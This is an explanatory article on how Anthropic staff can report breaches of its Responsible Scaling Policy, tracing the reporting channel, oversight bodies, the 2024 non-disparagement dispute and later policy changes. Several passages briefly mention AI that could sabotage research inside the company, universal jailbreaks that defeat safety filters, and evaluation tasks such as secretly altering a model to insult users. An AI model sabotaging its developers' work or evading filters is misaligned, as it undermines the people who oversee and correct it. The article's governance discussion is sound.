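# How Anthropic staff can report breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy

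## The policy, the officer, the board and the trust

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. Since September 2023 it has had a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its own rules for managing catastrophic risks from those models. "Catastrophic" here means the most severe harms, such as a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Since 2024, employees have been able to report suspected breaches of the policy internally, and anonymously if they prefer. How much a report can achieve depends on the rules, the executive who carries them out, and the two bodies above that executive: the board of directors and a trust that elects most of the directors.

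### What the RSP contains

The RSP is voluntary, and Anthropic can rewrite it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and the company still listed it as current in early December. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the RSP, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Five versions took effect between February and July 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, explains that in the first version the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced that design with one that separates what Anthropic will do alone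 from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's remaining binding commitments fall roughly into testing, safeguards, publication and governance. The testing duties centre on the Risk Report, the company's published assessment of the catastrophic risks of its models. For every model that a Risk Report covers, Anthropic must document evaluations of what the model can do and how it tends to behave, and their results. Risk Reports cover all publicly available models and some that only staff can use, including any that the company runs for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

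One safeguard duty, for example, requires Anthropic to maintain at least its "ASL-3" protections once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. (The label comes from the AI Safety Levels in earlier versions of the policy.) These protections include automated filters, called classifier guards, on what users ask and what the model answers, controls on who may bypass those filters, and security measures.

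The publication duties are the easiest to check from outside. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months; its *Risk Report* (2026) for August is one example. Governance duties mostly concern what happens inside the company. For instance, Anthropic must share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Maintaining the reporting channel is also a governance duty, so failing to investigate a report of a breach would itself be a breach.

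Other parts of the RSP bind the company less tightly. Anthropic says the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for improving its safeguards, are not hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one goal to build an internal method of finding ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company finished in October 2026. Finishing late would not by itself have broken the RSP, but leaving the missed goal out of the next Risk Report would have, because Anthropic has promised to discuss missed goals there.

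### What counts as noncompliance

Noncompliance is a failure by Anthropic, or by someone connected with it, to do what the RSP in force at the time requires. Even a minor delay can count. The first version required Anthropic to evaluate its models every three months, and in October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest round three days late. It judged that the delay posed minimal risk and attributed part of the problem to an ambiguous definition of the interval, but still listed the delay as a failure to meet the full letter of the policy. On the same day it adopted a new version with a six-month interval. The definition specifies the RSP in force at the time because the same delay would not have breached the new version.

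Lapses in safeguards are harder to classify. When Anthropic describes a protection in a Risk Report, it must either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy departures. If a system for monitoring the internal use of models stops working for a week, for example, that need not be noncompliance as long as the company records the gap and discloses it in the next report, but hiding the gap would be. An employee who sees only the broken monitor may not know whether the company is recording the gap or hiding it.

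Noncompliance is different from disagreement over a judgment that the RSP leaves to executives, though people often confuse the two. The chief executive and the RSO make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. Some of the thresholds also depend on the company's judgment. For example, Anthropic treats the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research as met if the company determines that certain conditions hold, including an observed or expected doubling of the rate of AI progress.

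That threshold came into dispute in the autumn of 2026. METR, an outside evaluator, agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had determined the research-acceleration threshold to be met. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. An employee who had shared METR's doubts in August would have had a serious and quite possibly correct disagreement with the executives, but no breach to report.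 There would have been a breach if, for example, staff had never run the evaluations the report described, or if the chief executive and the RSO had withheld internal criticism, which they must send to the board and the trust with the approved report.

The line is not always this clear. An employee might believe that executives adopted a conclusion they did not believe, to avoid the work a different conclusion would trigger. Anthropic says it intends its Risk Reports to be direct and candid, so such bad faith would at least go against the policy's expectations, though whether it breaks a rule is arguable. Such questions come up more often when a policy leaves more to discretion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers flexibility the fundamental design principle of version 3.0. If he is right, much of what might worry an employee will be a matter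 of judgment.

Noncompliance is also different from breaking the law. Anthropic could miss an RSP deadline without doing anything illegal, and a violation of employment or securities law might not involve the RSP. The company deliberately keeps the two separate. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than adopting a statutory definition, and it deals with legal requirements that go beyond the RSP in separate documents. When Anthropic first published its reporting policy, which sets out the channel, the whistleblower group AIWI pointed out that it covered suspected breaches of the RSP, while other misconduct fell under company policies that the public could not then read. A single act can be both a breach and a crime, and this overlap has grown since January 2026.

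### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Under section 4 of version 3.4, the RSO has at least these six duties:

1. to propose updates to the RSP when they are needed;
2. to approve decisions on developing or deploying models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments;
3. to check major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the RSP;
4. to oversee how the company carries out the RSP, including whether the work has enough resources;
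5. to receive reports of possible noncompliance and deal with them;
6. to make judgment calls on what the RSP means and how it applies.

Each of these duties makes sense on its own, but together they give the RSO several roles in the same dispute. For example, Anthropic might agree to let a partner use a model with some of the usual filters removed, and the RSO might check the contract and approve the deployment. If a researcher then came to believe that the arrangement goes further than the RSP permits and filed a report, the report would go to the RSO by default. The RSO would first have to decide whether the RSP forbids the arrangement, because interpreting the policy is also the RSO's job. If the wording turned out to be unclear, the RSO could propose new wording.

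There is a case for combining the roles, though it is weakest for the reports that matter most, those that question the RSO's own decisions. The RSO presumably knows the policy better than anyone else in the company and has the authority to hold up a deployment while someone investigates. Many reports will concern honest mistakes, and it makes sense to send those to the person best placed to fix them. A separate investigator with no power over deployments might well be slower and easier to ignore.

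Anthropic has adopted two partial remedies. Staff must have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and if a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. The first remedy is limited because the chief executive approves Risk Reports jointly with the RSO, so an executive who is independent of the RSO may still answer to someone who made the decision the complaint is about. The second depends on what counts as "conduct". A claim that the RSO concealed a test result clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear that a claim about a deployment qualifies merely because the RSO approved it, as the RSO generally does with such decisions.

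Two people are known to have held the post, both co-founders of the company. Sam McCandlish was the first, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024, according to the website AI Productivity. McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer. Kaplan is probably still the RSO in December 2026, since there is no sign that a successor has been publicly announced, but version 3.4 does not name the holder.

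### The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Board is Anthropic's board of directors, which has final authority over the company and approves every change to the RSP. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described seven seats as of early October. Common shareholders had filled two, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Yasmin Razavi held one on behalf of preferred shareholders. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and the fourth was vacant. Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).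 Under the structure set out before the sale in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an entity belonging to the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes for the directors whom the trust does not elect. The Board, which hears about reports every quarter, therefore includes both people who run the company and people whom an outside body selected.

That outside body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). It is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which means its trustees manage it in pursuit of an aim, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company and with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees choose their own successors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*,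 reported that Stubbs joined them in October 2026.

The trust appoints directors through Class T stock, which carries no right to profits but lets its holder elect and remove a fixed group of directors. Under the original timetable, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would start with one seat out of five, then get two and then three, a majority, as time passed or the company raised more money. The October 2026 registration statement keeps the principle that the trust's directors form a majority. This may not amount to control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the same filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust looks like a competent governance body but not specifically an AI safety body. Under the RSP, the trustees also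 receive regular briefings on risk, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, but the clause on noncompliance reports mentions only the Board.

### Why a company would want an anonymous channel

The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and has no inspector. Outsiders see Risk Reports with redactions, and the yearly outside review that Anthropic has promised covers procedure, not substance. Employees are often the only people who can know whether a filter was really running or whether staff carried out an evaluation as described. But they also have reasons to keep quiet, since the person responsible may be their manager or the executive who approved the decision, and holding up a release can make them unpopular with colleagues. Anonymous reporting removes some of this risk. It also helps the company, which can learn of a breach while there is still time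 to correct it and before the employee concludes that only a journalist will listen.

The contents of an anonymous report can still identify its author, and this risk is greatest for the most specialised concerns. If a complaint depends on a passage that appears only in the unredacted version of a Risk Report, whoever wrote the complaint must have received that version, and the RSP guarantees only that at least 200 people will receive it.

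## From a promise to a working reporting line, September 2023 to October 2024

Version 1.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 19 September 2023, contained Anthropic's first promise to give staff a way to report breaches. The last of its eight procedural commitments was to introduce a "non-compliance reporting policy" for Anthropic's commitments "as part of reaching ASL-3". The policy "should allow for anonymous feedback ...".

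That deadline had no date. ASL-3 was the level above the one Anthropic assigned to Claude 2, its model at the time. It applied to models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Anthropic thought the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant within a year or two. Breaches matter more when models are more dangerous, which is some reason to tie a reporting channel to the arrival of such models. But the duty to test for ASL-3 applied from the first day, so an employee might have seen the company skip one of those tests, among the most serious breaches possible under version 1.0, before there was any channel for reporting it.

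Version 1.0 also gave staff no explicit route to the Board. An "appropriate reporting chain" could have included directors, but Anthropic did not say who would be in it. The RSO had to send the Board and the LTBT a quarterly report "explicitly noting any deficiencies in implementation", and tell them sooner about any substantial failure. On that wording, a complaint about the RSO might have reached the Board only if the RSO passed it on. Anthropic also did not yet promise to investigate reports or to protect the people who made them.

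Anthropic had set up the channel by May 2024. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a long post of 20 May mostly about testing and security, says in one sentence that the company had "recently implemented" a policy that let employees anonymously report concerns to the RSO about how the company was carrying out the RSP. Anthropic had met its deadline early, since all its models were still at ASL-2 in October 2024. But the sentence left out most of what a nervous employee would want to know, including what happened to a report after the RSO received it and where to take a complaint about the RSO.

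Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee who often answered questions about the company on LessWrong, gave a few more details. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that scored AI companies on safety, had argued that companies should let staff and outsiders raise concerns with the board and some other staff, anonymously if they wished. Hatfield-Dodds told him that Anthropic's "recently formalized" policy met these criteria and that the forthcoming version 1.1 of the RSP would describe it. Version 1.1 never took effect. The next version was 2.0, in October, so for nearly five months the only public information about the policy was one sentence from the company and what its employees chose to add.

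### The dispute over non-disparagement clauses

The reporting line came up again in July 2024, in an argument about non-disparagement clauses, which are contract terms that forbid someone to criticise the company. These clauses matter for internal reporting because an employee whom the company ignores can normally leave and speak publicly, and a company that knows this has more reason to take reports seriously. Critics had recently attacked OpenAI, a rival developer, for putting departing employees' vested equity (shares they had already earned) at risk unless they signed such a clause.

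Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that he was confident Anthropic had done something similar, based on private information he could not share. He said the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise it and never to tell anyone about the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad.

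Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's RSO at the time, replied for the company. He wrote in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* that Anthropic had never tied such clauses to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had since decided that this routine use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the clauses from its standard agreements since 1 June. Anyone who had signed one was free to disclose it, he said, and Anthropic would not enforce an old clause against someone who wanted to raise safety concerns. The comment came from a new account, but Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed on Twitter that it was the company's official position.

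In his reply, McCandlish had expressed regret that some earlier agreements were "unclear" about whether people could mention the clause. Habryka called this a straightforward lie, because he was sure that at least one agreement had expressly forbidden disclosure. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in mid-2022, said his own agreement had been very explicit that he could not discuss its existence or terms, though he thought McCandlish might not have known about it. McCandlish then wrote that the company was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement", only that everyone was now free to talk about having signed one. This was close to an admission, but McCandlish did not give the plain yes that Habryka had asked for.

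Other questions stayed open. One commenter asked whether the company had given such agreements to all departing employees or only some, and how it chose. Another pointed out that companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss, and that Anthropic had apparently not offered such an agreement to one employee who left in mid-2023. Nanda asked whether Anthropic would still enforce the old clauses against criticism unrelated to safety. He later reported that the company had released him from his entire agreement, but that its position on other people remained unclear.

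A commenter with a start-up defended the company in part. He had received two severance templates, one from a leading investor and one from a leading law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. Someone who refused to sign would typically lose a few weeks' or months' extra pay, much less than all the equity they had earned. It is therefore fairly plausible that Anthropic's terms had an innocent origin in a lawyer's standard draft that nobody questioned. Common practice is less of an excuse for the timing. Anthropic had been removing the terms for a month before it said so publicly, which it did only after Habryka's accusation.

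The dispute probably explains why Anthropic added a commitment on these clauses to the RSP three months later, in version 2.0. The wording has not changed through version 3.4. The company promises not to bind current staff, former staff or job candidates to any such clause that could "impede or discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns". If it offers an agreement with such a clause, the clause "will not preclude raising safety concerns" or disclosing that the clause exists.

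Under this commitment, the company can still ask someone to promise not to criticise its products or managers, as long as the promise leaves room for safety concerns, a term the commitment does not define. A former employee who wanted to say that executives had misled staff about a contract might not know whether that counted as a safety concern. The guarantee about disclosure is firmer, and it directly addresses the secrecy that had most angered Habryka and others. It also acts as a check on the promises the company asks for, because people who can reveal a clause can let others judge whether it goes too far.

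Putting the promise in the RSP changed what staff could report. McCandlish had said in his first comment that any employee could use the anonymous line to "raise concerns about issues like this". In July 2024 it was doubtful that the line covered such issues, because version 1.0 of the policy contained no commitment about employment contracts. From October, a severance agreement that silenced safety concerns would have violated the policy.

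### Filing a report, step by step

McCandlish's mention of the line prompted a reader to ask who handled the complaints, what they covered, and what happened when the details of a report revealed who wrote it. Hatfield-Dodds replied by going through the process himself, and his account is the most detailed public description of the channel as it stood in 2024.

He began with the caveat that, in practice, he would post a concern on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, in whichever channel seemed most appropriate. He wrote that people occasionally did this for small questions, and that he was very confident colleagues would welcome more serious ones. For compartmentalised work, which only some staff may see, he might use a private channel, or message the team's leader if he had no access to it.

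If he did need the formal route, he would first have to find it. Anthropic uses short internal links for common documents, and he guessed there was one for this but could not remember its name. He searched the list of links beginning with "rsp-" and found "rsp-noncompliance". He added a few alternative names so that the next person who guessed would be more likely to find it.

The link opened the policy, a two-page PDF that set out its intended scope, the people it covered and the procedure. The PDF linked to an anonymous reporting platform run by another company. Anyone with the address could open the platform, so an employee could file a report from a personal device, which would leave less trace on Anthropic's systems, or after leaving the company.

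On the platform, the reporter would describe the concern and could upload documents. The platform would then issue a random password, which the reporter could use to log in later, add information and exchange messages with whoever was handling the case. This matters for anonymous reports because an investigator who receives a vague complaint and has no way to reply may have to drop it. With this system, the investigator could ask which evaluation or contract the reporter meant without learning who had written. A commenter on the May announcement had suggested this kind of two-way anonymous contact, apparently unaware that Anthropic might already have it.

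By default, the report would go to the RSO, who was then McCandlish. Staff who had a concern about the RSO, or did not trust the RSO to handle the matter, could report to the Board instead, where Daniela Amodei, the company's president, was the person responsible. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that how a report was then investigated and resolved would depend on the details.

He stopped with his cursor in the text box because he did not want to submit a nuisance report. His account is good evidence that the link, the policy and the platform were in place and that an ordinary employee could find them in a few minutes, although he did not remember what the link was called despite having publicly vouched for the channel. He had only his understanding of the policy to go on for what happens after someone submits a report, such as how fast the RSO replies or who else sees the report.

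### The objections, and his replies

The first objection was to the choice of Daniela Amodei, who is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. An employee with a complaint about Dario Amodei could take it to his sister or to McCandlish, who had founded the company with him. A commenter wanted employees to be able to contact a director other than the Amodeis. Hatfield-Dodds accepted the point. He thought that contacting Daniela Amodei about her brother would be fine, and that the problem would arise only for someone who also distrusted McCandlish, but he could see how a person who felt the need to be anonymous might find it uncomfortable. He said that if he had to make such a report that day, he would email another director, and that he would suggest adding that option.

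The commenter then asked whether any director had interests meaningfully separate from the Amodeis'. Another participant suggested Jay Kreps, whom the LTBT had formally selected, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had probably selected. That participant did not know how much the Amodeis had influenced either choice, and thought one should assume that any company's chief executive picked its board unless there was evidence otherwise. Hatfield-Dodds considered personal incentives an unhelpful way to predict how directors would behave. He said he would be comfortable going directly to either of the Amodeis with any issue he could imagine arising. He also pointed out that executives answer to the Board, most of whose members the LTBT was due to appoint from late 2024.

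These replies deal with different problems. A majority of trust-appointed directors would help a report that had already reached the full Board, but the objection was about who opens it. And Hatfield-Dodds's own comfort, which there is no reason to doubt, is weak evidence about colleagues who feel differently, since an anonymous channel exists mainly for people who would not raise the matter in person. (The trust-appointed majority was also still not in place in early October 2026.)

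Hatfield-Dodds wrote that when a report's contents could only have come from one person, there was "not much we can do" beyond the policy's strong commitments against retaliation, and he invited suggestions. This seems right, but it means that in such cases the platform's anonymity adds little and the employee depends on the company's promise not to retaliate. The choice of recipient also matters more, because the person who opens the report may recognise its author.

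Readers had also complained that the policy itself was private, starting in May in the comments on the LessWrong version of the company's announcement. One commenter could see no harm in publishing the details, except that they might prove weak and make Anthropic look bad. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a published PDF "doesn't mean much" compared with whether the company upholds the policy and expects staff to treat it as a real option, and said that Anthropic did both. He added that preparing internal documents for release takes time, and that someone might seize on a misreading.

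The commenter largely withdrew the insinuation that secrecy was a sign of a bad policy, conceding that companies get too little credit for publishing good ones. But he still wanted to see the details, because a company with a weak or fake system could publish the same announcement. As a compromise, he proposed that Anthropic show the policy to an outside auditor, who would publish an opinion of it. Another participant thought misreadings would do trivial harm, at worst prompting a few unkind remarks.

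Hatfield-Dodds was right that practice matters more than text, but that is a weak reason to withhold the text, because outsiders could not observe the practice either. The objection about Daniela Amodei shows that outsiders can find problems when they can read the details. In a short exchange, a stranger found a gap in the escalation route and an employee agreed to suggest a fix. The sentence that Anthropic published in May was not detailed enough for anyone to raise that objection.

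Another question under the May post was where an employee should take a concern serious enough for the government. Hatfield-Dodds thought this was mainly for governments to answer. Official whistleblower programmes, such as those of the American securities regulator and tax authority, operate regardless of what a company claims to allow, and he would have liked the government's AI Safety Institute to run something similar. But he did not see why a government would get involved in a private organisation's voluntary commitments. If a concern involved promises that Anthropic had made to the White House or at international summits, he would try the Commerce Department's whistleblower office or the institute. An employee who wanted to report only a breach of the RSP therefore had no obvious outside authority to turn to at the time.

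### Version 2.0

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes it as a more flexible and nuanced approach to risk. It was also much more specific than its predecessor about internal reporting. Anthropic committed to maintaining a process through which staff "may anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of any potential instances of noncompliance". It also promised a policy that would protect staff who made reports from retaliation and provide a way to escalate a report to "one or more members of the Board of Directors" if it related to the officer's conduct.

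Anthropic wrote that it "will also establish" this policy, although it had announced one in May and Hatfield-Dodds had described its escalation route and protections in July. The company may have meant to replace the two-page document, or the drafters may just have been using the future tense, as they did throughout the section. Either way, the protections were now public commitments. Until then, the company could have dropped them from an internal document without anyone outside noticing.

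Several duties were new. Anthropic promised to track and investigate every potential breach, whether or not someone had reported it. If it confirmed a breach, it would take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" and document it. The RSO had to notify the Board promptly of any noncompliance that posed material risk, but could report cases of minimal additional risk in a quarterly summary. The RSO would also tell the Board about overall trends, which could help directors see a pattern in reports that each looked minor.

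A footnote added that Anthropic would set up ways, separate from the process for noncompliance, for staff to raise any issue related to the RSP, including the overall risk of its models and the difficulty of carrying out the policy. Staff could then raise a concern that executives had underestimated a danger, even if the executives had broken no rule. But the promises of investigation and protection from retaliation appear only in the clause on noncompliance, so it is not clear that they covered staff who raised such concerns.

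Version 2.0 only slightly addressed the objection about the Amodeis. The phrase "one or more members" of the Board allowed the company to name a director other than Daniela Amodei, but also to keep her as the only one. The policy guaranteed escalation to a director only for complaints involving the RSO's conduct, so a complaint about the chief executive alone would have gone to the RSO.

Under version 1.0, the RSO's quarterly report on deficiencies went to both the Board and the LTBT. Under version 2.0, updates on noncompliance went only to the Board. The LTBT still received the company's reports on its models' capabilities and its safeguards, but nothing guaranteed that the trustees would hear about a breach. Anthropic's list of changes does not mention this change, which may have been an accident of redrafting. It still weakened oversight, because the trustees are further from the company's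 daily decisions than anyone else in the arrangement.

Anthropic also promised outsiders that it would "periodically release information on internal reports of potential instances of non-compliance" and on other difficulties in carrying out the policy. About once a year, it would pay a third party to check whether it had followed the RSP's main procedures. The company expected to revise the list of things to check as it went, since nobody had checked compliance with a policy of this kind before.

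### The four lapses

On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic also disclosed four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. The best known is that it finished a round of evaluations three days late. The company saw a benefit in the delay because it gave its teams time to improve their methods for drawing out what a model can do.

The most technical of the four lapses concerned the tests for autonomy. Version 1.0 listed five sample tasks, among them building a simple computer worm that spreads to unprotected machines and secretly altering an open-source language model so that it insults anyone who asks for its birthday. Anthropic had called these tasks placeholders and said they would almost certainly change. It then changed them without first updating the RSP, although the policy could be read as requiring an update first. The company believed the new tests were better, and they may well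 be.

Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as best-of-N (taking many answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model work through a problem in writing before it answers). This matters because a test that draws out too little of a model's ability can make a dangerous model look safe. Version 1.0 had called for the best techniques the company knew of. Anthropic considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low and said it had already disclosed the gaps in its internal report on the model.

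The remaining lapse was that, in one area of risk, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the intended safety margin. It had meant its tests to trigger well before a model became dangerous, leaving room for a sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It would test after every fourfold increase, so in theory no model could go from passing a test to being dangerous before the next one. The company said that no current technique could give confident predictions about this margin, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

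Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and nothing public contradicts that. It responded partly by tracking compliance better, but largely by changing the rules. Version 2.0 doubled the interval between evaluations, stopped specifying the tests in advance and dropped the sixfold margin. There were good reasons for this, since teams had been rushing to meet the three-month interval at the expense of better tests, and the margin was of little use when nobody could measure it. But the changes also reduced what an employee could report. Two of the lapses had depended on how ambiguous wording was read. Under a footnote in version 2.0, the company would follow the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive wherever the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, so their reading would decide whether a similar case was a breach.

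Anthropic wrote that it found the four lapses by reviewing its compliance with the policy. It did not mention the anonymous line, and nothing in the disclosure shows that staff reports revealed any of the lapses. At least one was more likely found through the work of Alignment Stress Testing, an internal team that Anthropic had described in May, whose job was to look for weaknesses in the company's evaluations. The team had raised the possibility that the tests of Claude 3 Opus drew out too little of what the model could do, and the Board had received its comments. This concern resembles the lapse over missing techniques, though Anthropic did not say that the two were connected.

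The silence is not strong evidence that nobody used the line. Anthropic might have left out an anonymous tip to protect the sender, and the people who ran the evaluations would have known about a three-day delay without a tip. Still, publishing only the number of reports would have exposed nobody. Anthropic promised that same day to release information about internal reports from time to time, and it could have started with that number, even if it was zero.

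## The reporting policy made public, 2025

Anthropic amended the RSP twice in 2025 without changing the clause on reporting noncompliance. In version 2.2, in force from 14 May 2025 until February 2026, the company still promised that it "will also establish" a reporting policy, a year after it had announced one. The amendments did change some of the rules that staff could report breaches of, and the May amendment shows how much a report depends on the wording in force.

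### The May 2025 amendment

The rule was the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without Anthropic's filters. Until May, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded from the threats Anthropic had to guard against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (roughly, very capable employees working for a government). In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded all "sophisticated" insiders. A footnote defines them by access rather than skill, as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The company still had to guard against employees without such access.

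Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" in its public version log. It justified the change separately for each danger that the standard addresses. For chemical and biological weapons, it feared that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model. It thought that a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the filters, was more likely to lead to this than theft, and that the few employees who could steal a model made little difference to the risk. For AI that can do research, it worried mainly that the AI would sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft.

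Eight days after the amendment, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" meant or how many employees could access them, and he guessed it could be a large share of the technical staff. He also pointed out that outside criminals often break in by taking over an employee's access, so a company that cannot stop its own staff may also fail to stop them.

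He also points out that employees who understand security can test it by asking themselves how easily they could steal the weights. Before the amendment, an engineer who concluded that it would be easy had initial grounds for reporting a breach, but afterwards an engineer with access to the relevant systems could reach the same conclusion without there being a breach to report.

Suppose an engineer noticed in early May that a colleague with temporary access could copy a model's weights without setting off an alarm. If the ASL-3 standard already applied to that model, the gap might well have been a breach. From 14 May the standard permitted the gap, so the company would no longer have had to fix it. A report about the earlier period would still have been valid, since noncompliance depends on the RSP in force at the time. But an investigator would first have had to find out whether the standard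 applied before 14 May, which depended on when executives decided they could not rule out the need for it.

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security had met the new standard but not the old one, which would have put the company out of compliance before the change. He based this on the timing of the change, but also offered innocent explanations. For example, until the amendment took effect, Anthropic might have used stricter temporary measures or deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage.

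Besides changing the security standard before the release, Anthropic had dropped its 2023 commitment to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. It had removed the commitment as an unnecessary complication by version 2.1 of the RSP, dated 31 March 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day Opus 4 was released, pointed out that the RSP set capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised. An employee who reported this in May would have been relying on a rule removed from the RSP at least seven weeks earlier.

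A spokesperson told Obsolete that Anthropic "would disagree" that it could update the policy at any time, because changes go through a defined process that needs the Board's approval. This means no executive can delete a rule alone after someone reports a breach of it, and the public change log makes a repeal visible. But the procedure doesn't prohibit changing a rule while a report about it is open, and the RSO, who receives the reports, is also one of the two people who propose changes.

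### The campaign for publication

Outsiders could follow changes to the RSP, but in mid-2025 they still could not read the reporting policy. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, graded it that July anyway. Its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scores seven AI companies on 29 features, apparently out of ten. Anthropic averaged 2.44, level with Meta and behind OpenAI at 3.56. ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems, scored 8.35.

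Anthropic's score partly reflected how little of its policy was public. It got 0 for making the policy accessible and only 4 for anonymous two-way contact between reporters and investigators, although Zac Hatfield-Dodds had described that feature on LessWrong a year before. It scored higher where the RSP itself covered the subject, with 8 for protecting people who report breaches of a safety framework and 7 for a separate route for complaints about senior executives. It also got 0 for confirming receipt of a report within seven days, for giving feedback within three months and for letting the reporter appeal. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the policy lacked those features or had them but wasn't public.

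On 30 July the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) launched a campaign in Washington to get such policies published. Its press release, *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (AIWI 2025), lists more than 30 backers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and Transparency International. WIN, an international network of whistleblowing organisations, joined along with some of its members (WIN 2025). According to *Call on AI Companies*, the campaign's launch post, OpenAI was the only one of the six targeted companies that had published its policy, and it did so only after a scandal over its contracts.

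The campaign had two demands. "Level 1" was the complete policy. AIWI's *AI Companies* says this should make clear whom the policy protects, what wrongdoing it covers, how staff can report, how investigations work, and what rights staff have to go outside the company. "Level 2" was evidence that the system worked, such as the number of reports and their outcomes. AIWI argued that companies had nothing to lose by publishing, because a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets, and that firms in other industries already published theirs. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

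In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) presented survey answers from several companies. Anthropic confirmed that its policy was not public and said it expected to share more "in the near future". It said that the people who handle whistleblowing could open an investigation on their own authority, even into senior management, and hire outside experts without approval. It also said that the policy protected staff who went to outsiders when internal channels failed, and that the protections covered former employees, contractors, research collaborators and suppliers. Anthropic gave these answers to multiple-choice questions, and nobody outside the company could check them against the policy.

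On 2 December, the journalist James Ball reported in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that Anthropic was about to publish its reporting policy. The policy was public by 18 December.

### What the December edition covers

The published document is the "RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy". AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic wrote it specifically for employees and Board members, but that research partners and organisations that evaluate models also seem able to use the channel. Their access matters because an outside evaluator may be the first to learn that a test never took place. It is less clear how evaluators would be protected, since Anthropic cannot demote someone who works elsewhere but can stop inviting them back.

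The December edition covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. In the FLI survey, Anthropic had indicated that its whistleblowing policy covered five kinds of concern: illegal conduct, breaches of its safety framework, credible safety concerns that break no particular rule, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading statements to outsiders about what its AI can do. Of these, only breaches of the safety framework clearly fall under the document Anthropic published a few weeks later. An employee whose manager pressures them to soften a test result would have to decide whether this was also an RSP breach before knowing which policy applied.

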